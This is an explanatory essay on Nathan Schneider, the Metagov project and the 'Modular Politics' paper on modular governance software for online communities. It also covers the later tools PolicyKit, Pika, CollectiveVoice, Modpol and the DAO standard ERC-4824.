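# Nathan Schneider, the Metagovernance Project and Modular Politics

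## The founding of Metagov and Schneider's part in it, 2019–2020

The Metagovernance Project, now called Metagov, is a US nonprofit research community that studies how people govern themselves online and builds tools and standards to help them do it. Governance here includes deciding who may join a group, who makes its rules, who settles disputes and how leaders can lose their posts. The project grew out of a Harvard seminar in 2019. Its best-known publication, *Modular Politics* (Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021), proposed that online communities should be able to assemble their governance from reusable pieces of software. Members have since built working tools along these lines and have recently begun to apply collective governance to AI systems.

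Nathan Schneider, the paper's first author, is a media scholar who came to online governance through cooperatives, businesses that their workers or customers own and run. In 2015 he helped organise a conference at The New School in New York on "platform cooperativism", the idea of running online platforms as cooperatives. He later wrote a book on the cooperative tradition, *Everything for Everyone* (2018). He is now an associate professor, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nathan Schneider* page, and sits on Metagov's board.

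### From a seminar to a nonprofit

Lawrence Lessig, a scholar of constitutional law, taught the seminar, "Governing Virtual Worlds", at Harvard Law School. His interest in the subject was partly practical. Takahashi reported in *Law professor Lawrence Lessig* that Lessig was helping Klang, a Berlin game studio, build the political framework for Seed, an online game for very large numbers of players. Joshua Tan was the seminar's teaching assistant, and Louis Kang was a guest lecturer. According to Metagov's website, Tan and Kang took the original idea for the project to Lessig, to Primavera De Filippi (another guest lecturer) and to Joi Ito, Kang's mentor.

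They had in mind a collaboration between Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, but the project became an independent nonprofit in January 2020, with Tan, Kang, De Filippi and Lessig as its first board and Tan as executive director. Eugene Leventhal, who had been running operations, took over as executive director in 2023, at first on an interim basis. Liz Barry followed in 2024 from the Computational Democracy Project and still held the post in July 2026, according to the programme for DWeb Camp's *Sustaining Infrastructure Track Kick-Off* (2026).

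In its original statement of purpose, Metagov claimed that users of newer games, social networks and blockchain platforms have a right to organise their own institutions, but noted that online this right extends only as far as the platform's architecture allows. For example, if a chat service lets only a group's creator remove people, the members cannot remove the creator even if they all agree to. Metagov used the term "metagovernance" for the way this architecture enables and limits users' power to create their own institutions, and for the way it governs how separate institutions interact, whether they are Telegram chats, open-source projects on GitHub, or courts and contracts that people have moved online.

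The term "metagovernance" is older than the project. Political theorists took it up in the 1990s, and Schneider, in *Governable Spaces* (2024), cites Bob Jessop's definition of it as the "organization of self-organization". Metagov's usage is closer to Jessop's than to the narrower one among blockchain users, who apply the term when one online organisation holds voting tokens in another, so that a vote among its own members can sway the other's decisions.

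### Schneider's role

Schneider was not on the first board, and Metagov credits the original idea to Tan and Kang, though some later descriptions list him among the founders. His *curriculum vitae* lists him as a member of the project's Core Group from 2019, a board member from 2022 and board president from 2023, but not as a founder. It also lists two grants for the project's general support in 2021, from the Henry Luce Foundation and One Project, so he helped raise money for the organisation before he joined its board.

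By June 2020 Schneider was presenting in public as a Metagov researcher. At *Governance Layers*, a workshop on 19 June, he and Amy Zhang, a computer scientist who had just finished her doctorate at MIT, showed two early experiments: CommunityRule, a web app for writing down a group's basic rules, and PolicyKit, a system for running governance processes inside Reddit and Slack (Schneider and Zhang, 2020). Later, as chair of Metagov's board, he advertised on his own website for a new executive director. Metagov's *People* page lists him on a board of four with Tan, Michael Zargham and B Cavello. Tan is the only one of the original four still on the board, and Lessig and De Filippi are now research directors.

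The confusion over who founded Metagov probably comes from the paper "Modular Politics". In a profile for grant-makers, Metagov traces its start in 2019 to both the seminar and the collaborative work on the paper. Schneider likewise writes that the project grew "from five of us writing a paper" to a community of a thousand or more. If writing the paper counts as part of the founding, all five authors have some claim to be called founders, but only two of them, Tan and De Filippi, were also on the first board. The documents support calling Schneider an "early core member", but not a "co-founder".

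Tan (2022) based a chapter of his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Institutions under composition*, on the Modular Politics paper and had to declare his share of the joint work. He describes himself as "the primary instigator with Nathan Schneider", and says that he developed most of the technical elements and the diagrams and contributed substantially to the conceptualisation, the background and the examples. He does not itemise what the others did, and the order of names gives little help, since the four after Schneider's are alphabetical. This is one participant's account, written to establish his own contribution, but it is consistent with Schneider's place as first author.

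### Implicit feudalism

Schneider coined the term "implicit feudalism" for the problem the group wanted to fix, and he was lecturing on it by October 2020. In *Implicit Feudalism*, an essay on the University of Colorado Boulder's site, he compared the online groups he knew with his mother's neighbourhood garden club. The club's annual handbook contains eight pages of bylaws, along with chapters on hospitality and flower arranging. Its members elected his mother president, and since the 1960s they have been able to look up what to do when they disagree.

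Schneider, meanwhile, was running an email discussion group of five hundred people on software that had no election tool, no procedure for disputes and no template for simple bylaws. He could improvise a vote, but nothing established what would count as a decision or obliged him to carry it out, so power stayed with whoever had an administrator's account.

Schneider calls this pattern feudal. Founders, administrators and moderators hold nearly unchecked power over their own community, typically under rules set by the platform company. The main pressure on them to behave well is that members can leave for a rival, but leaving can be hard if one's friends or professional contacts stay behind. Members can also complain, which social media make easy. Schneider and his co-author Seth Frey call this "affective voice", as distinct from "effective voice", which is speech that binds someone, such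 as a vote that removes a moderator. Online groups have plenty of affective voice but hardly any effective voice. Schneider says he means feudalism as a metaphor. He calls it "implicit" because many of the companies profess open and participatory ideals, while the hierarchy results from the features they did and did not build.

Schneider uses a history of software to answer the possible objection that people like it this way, or at least don't care enough to vote. In the late 1970s hobbyists began to run bulletin board systems, message boards that usually ran on one person's home computer and that others reached by telephone line. The owner, or "sysop", could shut the board down at any time and might be legally responsible for what users posted. The first specification for such software treated the operator as a technician with a few special powers for deleting messages, but later programs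 gave sysops fine-grained controls to censor and punish users. Email-list software gave list owners the same authority. Underlying this was the permission system of Unix-style operating systems, in which every user's rights derive from a single all-powerful "root" account.

LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world run on a machine at Xerox's research centre, shows how hard this was to escape. After a notorious case of abuse, its administrators let users make rules by petition. In 1996 they took back a veto, arguing that the law would hold somebody responsible for the hardware whatever the users decided.

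The argument so far is convincing about where the defaults came from but less conclusive about how much they matter. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", by which organisations drift towards rule by a few whatever their tools, and Schneider himself cites research that found oligarchic patterns on the wiki host Wikia and on Minecraft game servers. He replies that such outcomes look preordained once one sees what the software allows. He may be right, but some cases in his own history are hard to square with this. One of the big bulletin-board networks had access to a ballot-counting program called VOTEMGR, and another, OneNet, had a constitution under which members voted out their founder, yet most sysops carried on as before. Ownership of the machine and fear of liability seem to have mattered at least as much as missing features.

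Wikipedia and the Debian operating system, two exceptions that lasted, are the better evidence for the software explanation. Schneider notes that their democratic procedures took extensive planning and custom-built software. If democracy online appears mainly where people have the means to build it from scratch, then the difficulty of building it is part of the reason it is rare. He also concedes that near-absolute administrators can be sensible and efficient, especially when a community is young, and that much of what he argues for is still "untested supposition". The people around Metagov proposed to make self-government easier, which was necessary to find out whether members would take it up.

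### The Ostroms' framework

Software for building institutions needs some account of what institutions are made of. "Modular Politics" takes its account from Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, the political scientists who founded the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University. Their Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework came largely from studying how communities manage shared natural resources. Its basic unit is the "action situation", a game-like setting in which participants make individual choices and collective decisions under a set of rules.

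Tan works through an example from irrigation in Nepal. Several farmers draw on one reservoir, and those upstream take their water first. In the simplest version they take as much as they like, and when the reservoir is low the plots at the bottom get nothing. In the second version a monitor earns a fixed wage and can penalise overuse, so each farmer has to weigh the risk of a penalty. In a cleverer version the farmers take turns as monitor, and whoever is on duty gets the use of an extra field, which receives enough water only if everybody upstream has complied. Only the rules differ between the versions, and in IAD the participants normally help shape those rules.

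Action situations can also be nested. The meeting where farmers decide how to rotate the monitor's job would be an action situation too, and its result becomes a rule for the one in the fields. Elinor Ostrom used the word "holon" for this, borrowing it from the writer Arthur Koestler. A holon is a whole that is also part of something at another level.

Real arrangements usually don't divide neatly into separate units, and to describe this the Ostroms and their colleagues developed the idea of "polycentricity", in which several centres of power overlap, nest or compete. Schneider and colleagues give the example of storm water running in and out of a city, which no single body controls. Federal, state, county and municipal governments may all have a say in where it goes, as may planning, parks and waste departments, the courts, the legislature, NGOs and residents. Life online is similar. A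 person may gather a following on Instagram and then use it to raise money on Kickstarter, under two companies' rules at once.

IAD has been criticized for its commitments to rational choice, which treats people as pursuing their interests sensibly under given rules, and to methodological individualism, which explains what groups do by what individuals choose. A critic can fairly say that this leaves too little room for history, or for how people come to have their interests and identities. Others have argued that IAD is basically compatible with critical work on power and culture. Schneider and colleagues raise the criticism themselves and call it credible. They do not try to refute it, but still adopt the framework as a promising basis. The objection is stronger here than they acknowledge, because implicit feudalism is a historical explanation. It concerns habits that outlasted the machines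 they came from and users who no longer notice that they have no vote. A model that begins with individuals choosing under rules is poorly suited to describing people who have never thought of wanting different rules.

They chose IAD anyway for reasons to do with design. Political theory since Plato and Aristotle has mostly sorted whole systems into types such as monarchy and democracy, which gives a community a few options but no instructions for building them. Work on organisational design does offer instructions, but it has tended to assume a powerful designer, such as a founder, chief executive or administrator, which is the arrangement Schneider was complaining about. IAD starts from the participants. The Ostroms and their colleagues based it on close study of actual institutions, many of them Indigenous or non-Western, so it does not presume that theorists already know every form that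 works. They also meant it to become a practical tool, and the "D" originally stood for "Design".

The IAD framework also breaks institutions into parts that combine, which is how programmers like to work. But as Schneider and colleagues point out, IAD scholars had never rigorously formalised which ties between action situations are possible, and a programmer has to define those ties precisely.

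## The Modular Politics paper, 2020–2021

"Modular Politics" describes a kit of software parts that an online community could use to give itself juries, political parties, term limits or formal debates, and explains how the parts would connect. Schneider, De Filippi, Tan, Zhang and Frey posted a first version in May 2020 and published the final one in 2021 in a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery.

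Schneider had already had to assemble such a kit by hand. In 2017 he helped found Social.coop, a cooperative whose members run their own server for Mastodon, an open-source social network similar to Twitter. Mastodon leaves control with the server's administrator, so the members added a separate program, Loomio, for discussion and voting. They also needed a wiki for their bylaws, the payment site Open Collective for dues and expenses, and chat rooms for their working groups. The arrangement worked, but everybody had to create too many accounts, and he writes that it still felt like a hack.

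### Four design goals

The model has four goals. Modularity means platform operators and community members can create, import and arrange parts that work together. Expressiveness means the parts can carry out as wide a range of processes as possible. Portability means people can take a tool written for one platform and reuse or adapt it on another. Interoperability means governance systems on different platforms can share data and influence each other's processes.

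Portability and interoperability are easy to confuse. Portability lets a chess club copy a gaming guild's election software, while interoperability lets the result of the guild's election automatically change who can post in the chess club.

To show what modularity would be like for ordinary users, Schneider imagines better tools for a real group near his home, the residents of a manufactured-home park who bought out their landlord and formed a cooperative. In his scenario, after a few years with a single board, the residents decide they would rather run the park through working groups. They replace their platform's Board plugin with one for interconnected Circles, without having to write new software or move the whole community to another site.

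Any standard has to compromise between modularity and expressiveness, because parts fit together only if they exchange information in a shared format. Suppose every voting tool has to return a yes or a no. Other tools could then use the result of any vote, but a community that ranks five options, or wants to record why the minority objected, could not pass that information on. A general programming language would let communities express nearly anything, but each would end up with one-off code that others could hardly reuse.

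### The parts of the model

The outermost part is the Platform, which is the host software, such as a social network or a game. The Platform's operator sets up an Instance, which is one implementation of Modular Politics inside that host. The Instance contains Orgs, semi-autonomous units that govern themselves. An Org is a software version of Elinor Ostrom's holon and can contain other Orgs, as a gardening forum might contain a committee that looks after its seed exchange.

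Orgs act through Modules. A Module is a configurable software package that carries out a governance process, such as a vote or a jury. Its editable settings, such as the length of a term of office or the share of votes a proposal needs, are its Policies. Members who can't program could therefore redesign their institutions to some extent by changing a Policy or swapping one ready-made Module for another.

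Users are the people or accounts that take part, and Resources are the things they make decisions about, such as posts, channels or money in a game. A Monitor is a Module that measures and reports conditions in the system, such as how many members voted last month, but cannot change anything. Unlike the monitor in Tan's irrigation example, it cannot impose penalties. A community that wanted penalties would have to connect the Monitor's report to another Module that could impose them.

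Each part's powers depend on permissions, which start with the Platform's operator and pass down through the Instance to its Orgs and their Modules. If a social network lets the Instance hide posts but not close accounts, no Org inside it can close an account, even by unanimous vote.

Schneider and colleagues illustrate these parts with an invented online game, Guilded Age, in which players form guilds. In one scenario, guilds on two different servers make a contract, and when one side breaks it, the software automatically pays restitution to the other. Such a contract would be useful because groups on separate servers normally have no court in common. The guilds have to give up control over some of their money in advance, since otherwise the one at fault could refuse to pay. Somebody or something also has to establish that a breach took place. Software can detect that a guild failed to deliver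 a hundred gold coins by Friday, but it can't easily detect bad faith, so a contract that mentioned bad faith would need a further Module, perhaps a jury with members from both guilds.

### A jury for the sculpture group

In a more everyday example, a group of sculpture enthusiasts on a social network want to decide for themselves which posts to remove. They use their existing referendum Module to adopt a jury Module. For each case, the jury Module draws five volunteers at random and takes the post down only if none of them objects. A Monitor publishes the results.

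The jury decides what happens to one post, using a procedure the group adopted by referendum for all such decisions. If the published results look bad, the group can hold another referendum, so its members can change the institution from inside.

The rule that a single objection saves a post is a Policy, and the members could switch to a majority rule without replacing the jury. Schneider and colleagues do not calculate how much difference this would make. If each juror independently favours removing a post with probability 0.8, the original rule removes it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If three votes out of five are enough, the probability is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or about 0.94. The same calculation gives the following figures for other values of the juror's probability.

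| Chance that each juror favours removal | Chance of removal if all five must agree | Chance of removal if three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 99.9% |

Under the unanimity rule, the jury almost never removes a post that most people find harmless, but it also leaves up many posts that most people want removed. Under majority rule, it removes most of those, but it also removes about one in seventeen posts that only a fifth of potential jurors dislike. Changing one Policy produces a different institution, even though both versions are "a jury of five volunteers".

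Real jurors would not be independent, since they belong to the same group and may have read the same angry thread. If all five always thought alike, both rules would remove the first post 80% of the time, so in practice the gap would probably be smaller than the one between 33% and 94%. Volunteers may also be stricter or more lenient than the average member. Still, a setting can be very easy to change while its effects are hard to foresee, which is a good reason to have the Monitor.

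Schneider and colleagues also describe how the founder of an open-source project could use the same kit to share control with contributors. Founders have done this without such a kit. In *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025), Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of the governance documents of 637 projects on GitHub. The later versions named more roles and actions and covered them more evenly. The developers of the programming language Python, who had worked under a single leader for decades, gathered proposals for a new form of government through the system they already used to discuss technical changes.

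Noori, Zhang, Frey and their colleagues see such improvisation as a sign that projects need shared, purpose-built tools. That seems right but incomplete. Python got its elected board without them, and a Module could help in the example only if the founder wanted to give up power. The governance documents also show only what projects wrote down, and a founder can remain in charge even when the documents list many other roles.

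### An open standard

There were three ways to put the model into practice. One organisation could run it as a central service that many platforms connect to. Programmers could write it as a blockchain application, which runs on a shared network with no single owner. Or people could agree on an open standard, a public specification that anybody can implement in their own software, as with email.

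Schneider and colleagues chose the open standard because they wanted governance to become a layer of the internet that would grow as communities shared their components and data. The alternatives, a central service and a blockchain, fit this aim less well. The owner of a central service could change its terms or shut it down, and would have much the same power over communities that platform companies already have. A blockchain avoids that problem, but a gardening forum, for example, would have to adopt one to hold an election. The forum's posts would also remain on the operator's server, so a vote to delete one would have no effect unless the operator had connected the server to the blockchain.

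An open standard does not necessarily prevent concentrated power either. Schneider observes that a few companies came to dominate email through friendly interfaces and market power, although it is an open, decentralised protocol. The same could happen to a governance standard if most communities ended up using one large company's version of it.

### Who controls the permissions

All permissions in the model ultimately come from the Platform's operator. A group's jury may bind its moderators, but nothing in the design prevents the operator from overruling the jury or removing the Instance. The model therefore directly addresses only the administrators, who are the lower level of implicit feudalism, and not the company above them.

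*Decentralizing Platform Power* (Jhaver, Frey and Zhang, 2021) contrasts Reddit with Mastodon. Both consist of many communities with their own moderators and rules, but Reddit's management can ban a community or interfere in how it runs itself, and nobody has that power over the whole of Mastodon. A later revision added an example from 2023, when Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, pushed through changes to combat a protest by the site's volunteer moderators.

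"Modular Politics" places its design among proposals for a "marketplace of governance services", from which users could choose the methods they like. Its other examples include the shared blocklists that let Twitter users block large numbers of accounts at once. Those lists relied on the access Twitter gave to outside software, and a Modular Politics Instance on a company's platform would similarly depend on the access that company allowed.

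Some central power may be worth keeping. As Jhaver and colleagues point out, local groups without a central authority have more trouble with coordinated harassment, such as the spread of sexual images without the subject's consent. Central power can also be limited. The Wikimedia Foundation hosts Wikipedia, but bylaws restrict its power over the communities that write it. Where users own the server, as at Social.coop, the operator already answers to them. The objection is strongest for large commercial platforms, where most people are.

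Schneider gives a reason to doubt that a commercial operator would hand over real power. He argues that a company legally liable for what happens on its service has to avoid software that lets users overrule its executives. A company could also take half-measures. In 2009 Facebook held a user referendum on a policy change, and Schneider thinks the company almost certainly designed it to miss the quorum that would have made it binding. In a Modular Politics referendum the quorum would be a Policy, and the Facebook episode suggests that who can edit that Policy matters a great deal. But Schneider also argues that platform companies have "hoarded the blame" along with the power, so some of them might be glad to share both.

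Three years after the paper, Schneider proposed a legal remedy in *Governable Spaces*. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Under his proposal, platforms would have this immunity only if they shared power with their users by giving them tools "on the order of modular politics" such as elections, petitions, boards and juries.

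No published critique seems to address "Modular Politics" by name, but Monteiro (2026) makes a similar point in *Platform Federalism*, a work of legal scholarship. He writes that the legislators who passed Section 230 expected users to control what they saw online, largely with third-party filtering tools. Those tools faded into obscurity, and the platforms took control instead. He warns that current proposals to give users more choice, by making platforms interoperable or splitting off some of their services, could repeat the mistake because they include no structures for users to make decisions together.

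Modular Politics escapes part of this criticism because it consists of structures for collective decisions. However, it has no means of getting the operator to cede authority, which is Monteiro's focus. He proposes that users and the platform agree on a compact through collective bargaining. Communities would have primary authority over content rules, ranking algorithms and interface features, while the platform would keep a specified list of powers. The law could make immunity from liability depend on this arrangement. In terms of the model, the compact would fix the top-level permissions so that the operator could not withdraw them at will. The two proposals complement each other rather well, because communities that bargained for such authority would need some way to exercise it.

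### Oppressive uses

Modular Politics can express almost any institution, including bad ones. A community could use it to install a leader for life, with a Module that expels anyone who asks for an election. Schneider and colleagues accept that people could build oppressive regimes with their model. They suspect that more flexible tools would on the whole bring more accountability, but research would have to test this.

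In the 1970s, the feminist writer Jo Freeman argued that groups without clear procedures tend to fall into rigid hierarchies, and that members outside the inner circle can't tell how decisions are made. Explicit rules would at least let members of a Modular Politics Org see who holds power, and give them specific rules to object to.

The evidence from online communities is less encouraging. Noori and colleagues cite earlier work by Frey and others on game communities that host their own servers, which found that the most successful ones had given their administrators even more power. A successful server isn't necessarily accountable to its members, and may treat them badly. But if communities with strong administrators flourish, others that are free to copy any Module may copy theirs. Tools that make every form of government equally easy could therefore spread the feudal one further. This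 evidence makes the suspicion look doubtful as a general rule, though it could still hold for communities that set out to be democratic.

Schneider notes that Parler, one of the networks to which racist and authoritarian groups moved after larger platforms removed them, pioneered user juries for enforcing its few content rules. He concedes that "No system will be neutral". Someone has to choose which Modules a new Org starts with, and many communities will probably never change them. On Karrot, a European food-sharing platform, a local community can remove a member only through a group process, so no administrator can do it alone. That default favours a different view of how groups should work than a default that lets the founder decide everything.

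### What the paper left unproved

Schneider and his colleagues had no prototype of the model when they published it. Their examples show that its parts can describe a jury, a contract between guilds and a change of leadership. They acknowledge that they have not proved how expressive the model is, or that communities using it would invent new forms of governance faster.

Expressiveness is probably harder to prove than the examples in "Modular Politics" suggest, because some ways of deciding leave nothing for a program to count. In *Governable Spaces*, Schneider quotes a 1958 book by C. L. R. James, Grace Lee Boggs and Pierre Chaulieu on dockworkers who "do not like votes" and who sense the general feeling and act on it. The dockworkers did without the definite event that a Module needs to settle a matter. Schneider and the political scientist Federica Carugati have since assembled a database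 of collective institutions from many periods and cultures, which would provide good test cases.

The paper also lists unexamined political biases in its model among its limits. The model is probably biased towards people who enjoy writing rules, since it expresses everything as an explicit procedure. Schneider and others examined some of these biases later, when they wrote Modpol, a governance toolkit for a multiplayer game. University of Colorado Boulder (2022) introduced Modpol as an experiment with the paper's design goals. Schneider writes that turning the framework into code forced them to confront their assumptions and biases more directly than describing it in words had.

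Finally, the model depends on a civic culture that software cannot supply. Members have to turn up, understand what they are voting on and accept results they dislike. Schneider found out how hard this is in 2021, the year the paper came out, when the founder of Gitcoin, a cryptocurrency donation platform, asked him to be a "steward" to whom other members could delegate their votes. Although he had helped write a theory of online self-government and Gitcoin had working tools for it, he could not keep up with the forum, the chat channels and the calls. He remembers casting only one vote, in a test poll about pineapple on pizza.

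## Software built around the proposal, 2020–2024

Amy Zhang was building governance software while she and her co-authors were still revising "Modular Politics". *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein 2020) describes a system in which members of an online community write their decision procedures as short programs, which the system runs on Slack, Reddit or Discord. PolicyKit did not derive from the Modular Politics model and has its own design and vocabulary, but the two share an author and both draw on the Ostroms' framework, and Zhang and her colleagues thank the Metagov group for feedback.

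### A jury for renaming a channel

On most platforms, the software decides whether somebody may do something by looking up that person's permissions. PolicyKit runs a procedure instead. What the person wants to do is an "action", and a "policy" is the short program that decides whether the action may go ahead. (This is not the same as a capitalised Policy in Modular Politics.)

Zhang and colleagues use the example of a Slack group in which a random jury of three members has to approve any new channel name. When someone renames a channel, a listener on PolicyKit's server detects the change and runs the group's policies on it. The renaming policy draws three jurors. Nobody has voted yet, so PolicyKit immediately restores the channel's old name and sends the jurors a message asking them to deliberate. They vote by adding an emoji to the message. PolicyKit keeps checking the count and renames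 the channel as soon as two jurors have voted yes. If that doesn't happen within two days, the proposal fails.

The new name is therefore briefly visible before PolicyKit undoes the change. That hardly matters for a channel name, but it would for a post containing someone's home address.

The program for this jury is about a page of Python, and some of its effects are easy to miss. It draws jurors from all the members, so it can pick the person who proposed the new name. It counts only yes votes, so a juror who never opens Slack has the same effect as one who votes no, and a proposal stays open for two days even if all three jurors quickly vote no. If everybody likes the new name but each juror has only a 30% chance of voting in time, the proposal passes with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. A member who noticed one of these problems and could program could fix it with a few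 more lines of code.

PolicyKit has some protections against such mistakes. Every member can read the policies and a log of the decisions made under each one. A group can also test a policy without letting it take effect, then check the log to see what it would have done.

Policies can govern changes to the policies themselves. Zhang and colleagues took this idea from Elinor Ostrom's finding that in successful communities the people affected by the rules can help change them. A new community starts with a single policy, which requires a majority vote for any change to its governance.

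To evaluate the system, Zhang and colleagues wrote programs for a range of institutions, including Wikipedia's process for promoting administrators, an election with a 25% quorum, and a two-round caucus that drops candidates with fewer than five votes. The examples are good evidence that short programs can express many kinds of procedure. Zhang and colleagues left field studies to later work, so the examples are not evidence that communities would adopt the procedures or find that they worked well.

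They also acknowledge that one of the community's administrators has to install PolicyKit and can remove it at any time, and that PolicyKit cannot override the platform's own rules. Modular Politics shares this weakness.

### Voting on grocery bills

People discuss many decisions on one service but have to carry them out on another. A group may talk on Slack but keep its money on Open Collective, where only administrators can approve expenses. Metagov Gateway, which is open-source software, connects such services. According to Metagov, it supports nine, including Slack, Discord, GitHub, Open Collective and the voting tool Loomio. It gives PolicyKit much the same commands for each, such as starting a vote or sending a notice. A policy can then detect a new expense on Open Collective, hold a vote on it in Slack or Loomio, and send the result back. PolicyKit's documentation has worked examples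 for both Slack and Loomio votes.

Metagov turned this combination into CollectiveVoice, an application that needs no programming. According to Metagov's *Project Spotlight*, the team first interviewed 15 leaders of self-governing groups in the US and Europe, including mutual aid groups, open-source projects and co-living communities. Their groups used several digital tools, and the leaders wanted different procedures for different expenses. For example, a small recurring bill might need approval from one other member, while a large one-off purchase might go to a jury of four.

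In May 2023 the team began a pilot with Mutual Aid Medford and Somerville (MAMAS), whose members buy about $7,500 of groceries a month for people in their area and claim the money back. A MAMAS representative set up a policy under which each claim on Open Collective triggered a Slack post, where members voted for or against the claim with emojis. CollectiveVoice approved the claim if enough people voted in favour, and automatically rejected it if too few did or if there were votes against.

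After three months, the team asked Skyler Karzhevsky, one of the lead organisers, how the pilot had gone. Metagov reports that the policy spread work among the leaders, made decisions more transparent and democratic, and increased participation. The pilot shows that a real group could set up the software and use it to spend money, which nobody had shown for the examples in the PolicyKit paper. The claim about participation is much weaker, because Metagov does not say how many people took part in decisions before or during the pilot, and Karzhevsky is also one of the article's three signatories.

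Even a rise in the count would have been hard to interpret without a comparison group. More members might have voted because the group was growing, or because researchers were interested in it. One pilot also can't show how the rule would work in a less active group, where a volunteer who had already paid for the food could lose the money because too few people looked at Slack.

### Writing policies without code

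PolicyKit risked shifting power from administrators to programmers, because its policies are written in Python. Wang, Vincent and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this with Pika, a web form for writing policies. The user chooses an action, such as renaming a channel, and can limit the policy to certain cases, such as changes by ordinary members. The user then picks a procedure, such as a jury or a ranked vote, and adds extras like reminders to people who haven't voted. Pika translates these choices into Python code for PolicyKit. Zhang was on the team, and several other members also worked on CollectiveVoice.

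Wang and colleagues tested the form over video calls with ten people who had experience running communities but were not programmers. After an introduction of about 18 minutes, they asked each person to write two policies. One required a consensus vote before anyone could join a private channel, and the other started an election for administrators whenever somebody posted a certain command. Nine of the ten completed the first task. One person had to leave early, and seven of the other nine completed the second.

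Seven programmers also took part, writing both policies in Pika and then one of the two, chosen at random, in PolicyKit's code. The average times, excluding failed attempts, were as follows.

| Policy | Non-programmers using Pika | Programmers using Pika | Programmers writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on new channel members | 7.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 19.9 minutes |
| Election of administrators | 8.6 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 21.6 minutes |

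From these times, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-programmers using Pika were about 2.5 times as fast as programmers writing code, and that programmers were about five times as fast with Pika as without it. The samples are tiny, since only three or four people can have coded each policy, and leaving out the failures makes the non-programmers look somewhat faster than they were. But the conditions favoured writing code, because the programmers had already solved both tasks in Pika, could copy from an example and didn't have to debug anything. The difference is large enough that a bigger study would probably find it too.

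Between them, the participants proposed more than 25 policies. Pika could already express many of these, but it reacts only to events, so it could not respond to a lasting condition. One proposal was to hold an election if a channel's administrator had been inactive for a month. Inactivity triggers no event, so Pika would never start the election. In Modular Politics, a Monitor could detect the inactivity.

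Four of the ten non-programmers spent half their time wording messages to members, such as those explaining a result or welcoming somebody to a channel. These messages, which a programmer might treat as an afterthought, are most of what other members see of a procedure.

All of this took place in a controlled setting, with participants the researchers had recruited mainly through mailing lists on community governance. Wang and colleagues mention that three years after PolicyKit's release, only a few communities were actively using it.

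### Schneider's own tools

Schneider's team at the University of Colorado Boulder started from the Modular Politics paper. Their toolkit, Modpol, is for Minetest, an open-source building game that resembles Minecraft. They wrote it in Lua, a small programming language that the game supports. The university's *Introducing Modpol, a Game Mod for Governance* explains the main design choices. Powers belong to groups, called "orgs" as in the paper, never to individual users. An org makes decisions by the consent of all its members unless it adopts another method. New orgs form inside existing ones and inherit their rules.

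Players can still create an autocracy, for example by delegating decisions to an org with one member, but they have to choose it. The consent default reverses implicit feudalism. The team believes it matches how groups of friends usually decide things, which seems right for a handful of friends. Consent becomes hard to get in larger groups. If each member independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to a proposal, a five-member org will agree unanimously 77% of the time, and a twenty-member org 36%. An org that outgrew the consent rule could find it hard to drop, since doing so would presumably require everyone's consent too.

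CommunityRule, the web app that Schneider presented in 2020, produces documents but does not enforce the rules in them. The first version was a list of questions about how a group should work. In the current one, users drag governance modules onto a page, then nest and adjust them. They can publish the result in a public library, where other groups can copy and change it. Schneider writes that he and his colleagues developed the app in consultation with open-source communities and with mutual aid groups that formed early in the COVID-19 pandemic. When they noticed that people found the ready-made templates useful, they published a set as a booklet.

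An administrator can ignore a document written with CommunityRule, but the garden club's members follow their handbook even though it has no means of enforcement either. CommunityRule is also the only one of these tools that any group can use without permission from a platform or administrator. Zhang and colleagues included a place for written guidelines in PolicyKit because no program can check whether people "Assume good intentions".

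### A common interface for DAOs

Schneider and colleagues had hoped to put their model into practice as an open standard, but none of these tools is one. Blockchain users came closest to producing one. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, runs partly through code on a blockchain. Its members vote on proposals, and the code can carry out the result, for example by paying a grant. At a conference in 2021, people from Metagov and several makers of DAO software were talking when one of them asked whether a standard for DAOs already existed. None did, and the group decided to start building one, according to DAOstar, the project they then founded to write it. In another document, DAOstar says Metagov aims to promote DAOs as a potential "governance layer for the internet", which echoes the subtitle of the Modular Politics paper.

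The result was Ethereum's *ERC-4824*, which early documents call EIP-4824. A DAO that follows the standard publishes a web address, the "daoURI", for a file that links to lists of the DAO's members, proposals, past activity and blockchain contracts, and to a text document explaining how the DAO governs itself. Anyone writing a directory or a voting app can then look up this information in the same way for every DAO that uses the standard. The standard provides no way to check whether the information is true.

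The standard's developers deliberately left governance out of it. They found that one DAO framework, Compound, gives a proposal one of eight statuses, such as "Queued" or "Defeated", while another, Tribute, has only three. The standard has a free-text field for the status, so a program can use it to find any DAO's proposals but not to determine reliably which ones have passed. The developers faced the compromise between modularity and expressiveness that Schneider and colleagues had described, and they kept the common part small so that the standard could accommodate every DAO.

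DAOstar presented the standard to more than 15 DAOs connected with Optimism, a blockchain network, and three decided to adopt it, two of them, ShapeShift and Unlock, by unanimous vote. ShapeShift had published its address by September 2023, but DAOstar wrote that Unlock was by then holding a second vote on whether to do so. Members of Aave DAO, a lending project, also voted for adoption around that time.

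Adoption by the makers of DAO software may matter more, because their users don't have to do anything. Aragon built the interface into its framework, according to its developer documentation page *IEIP4824*, and Snapshot did the same in a new version of its voting system. A proposal on Goverland that the Arbitrum DAO join them lists Treasure, 1inch and the Optimism Collective as further adopters. Such lists come from people trying to persuade another DAO to adopt the standard. An earlier list, in the proposal to 1inch on Goverland, mixes frameworks that had adopted it with others that had only promised to. It's also unclear how many programs read the addresses that DAOs publish.

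### How far the tools met the four goals

Of the paper's goals, the software comes closest to meeting modularity and expressiveness. A PolicyKit user can write nearly any procedure that responds to an event, and a Pika user can replace a jury with a ranked vote by choosing from a menu. The two goals conflicted, however. Wang and colleagues considered a filter that would recognise a command followed by any kind of information, which would have allowed more kinds of policy. They expected it to confuse non-programmers, so they provided narrower filters, such as one for a command followed by a list of members.

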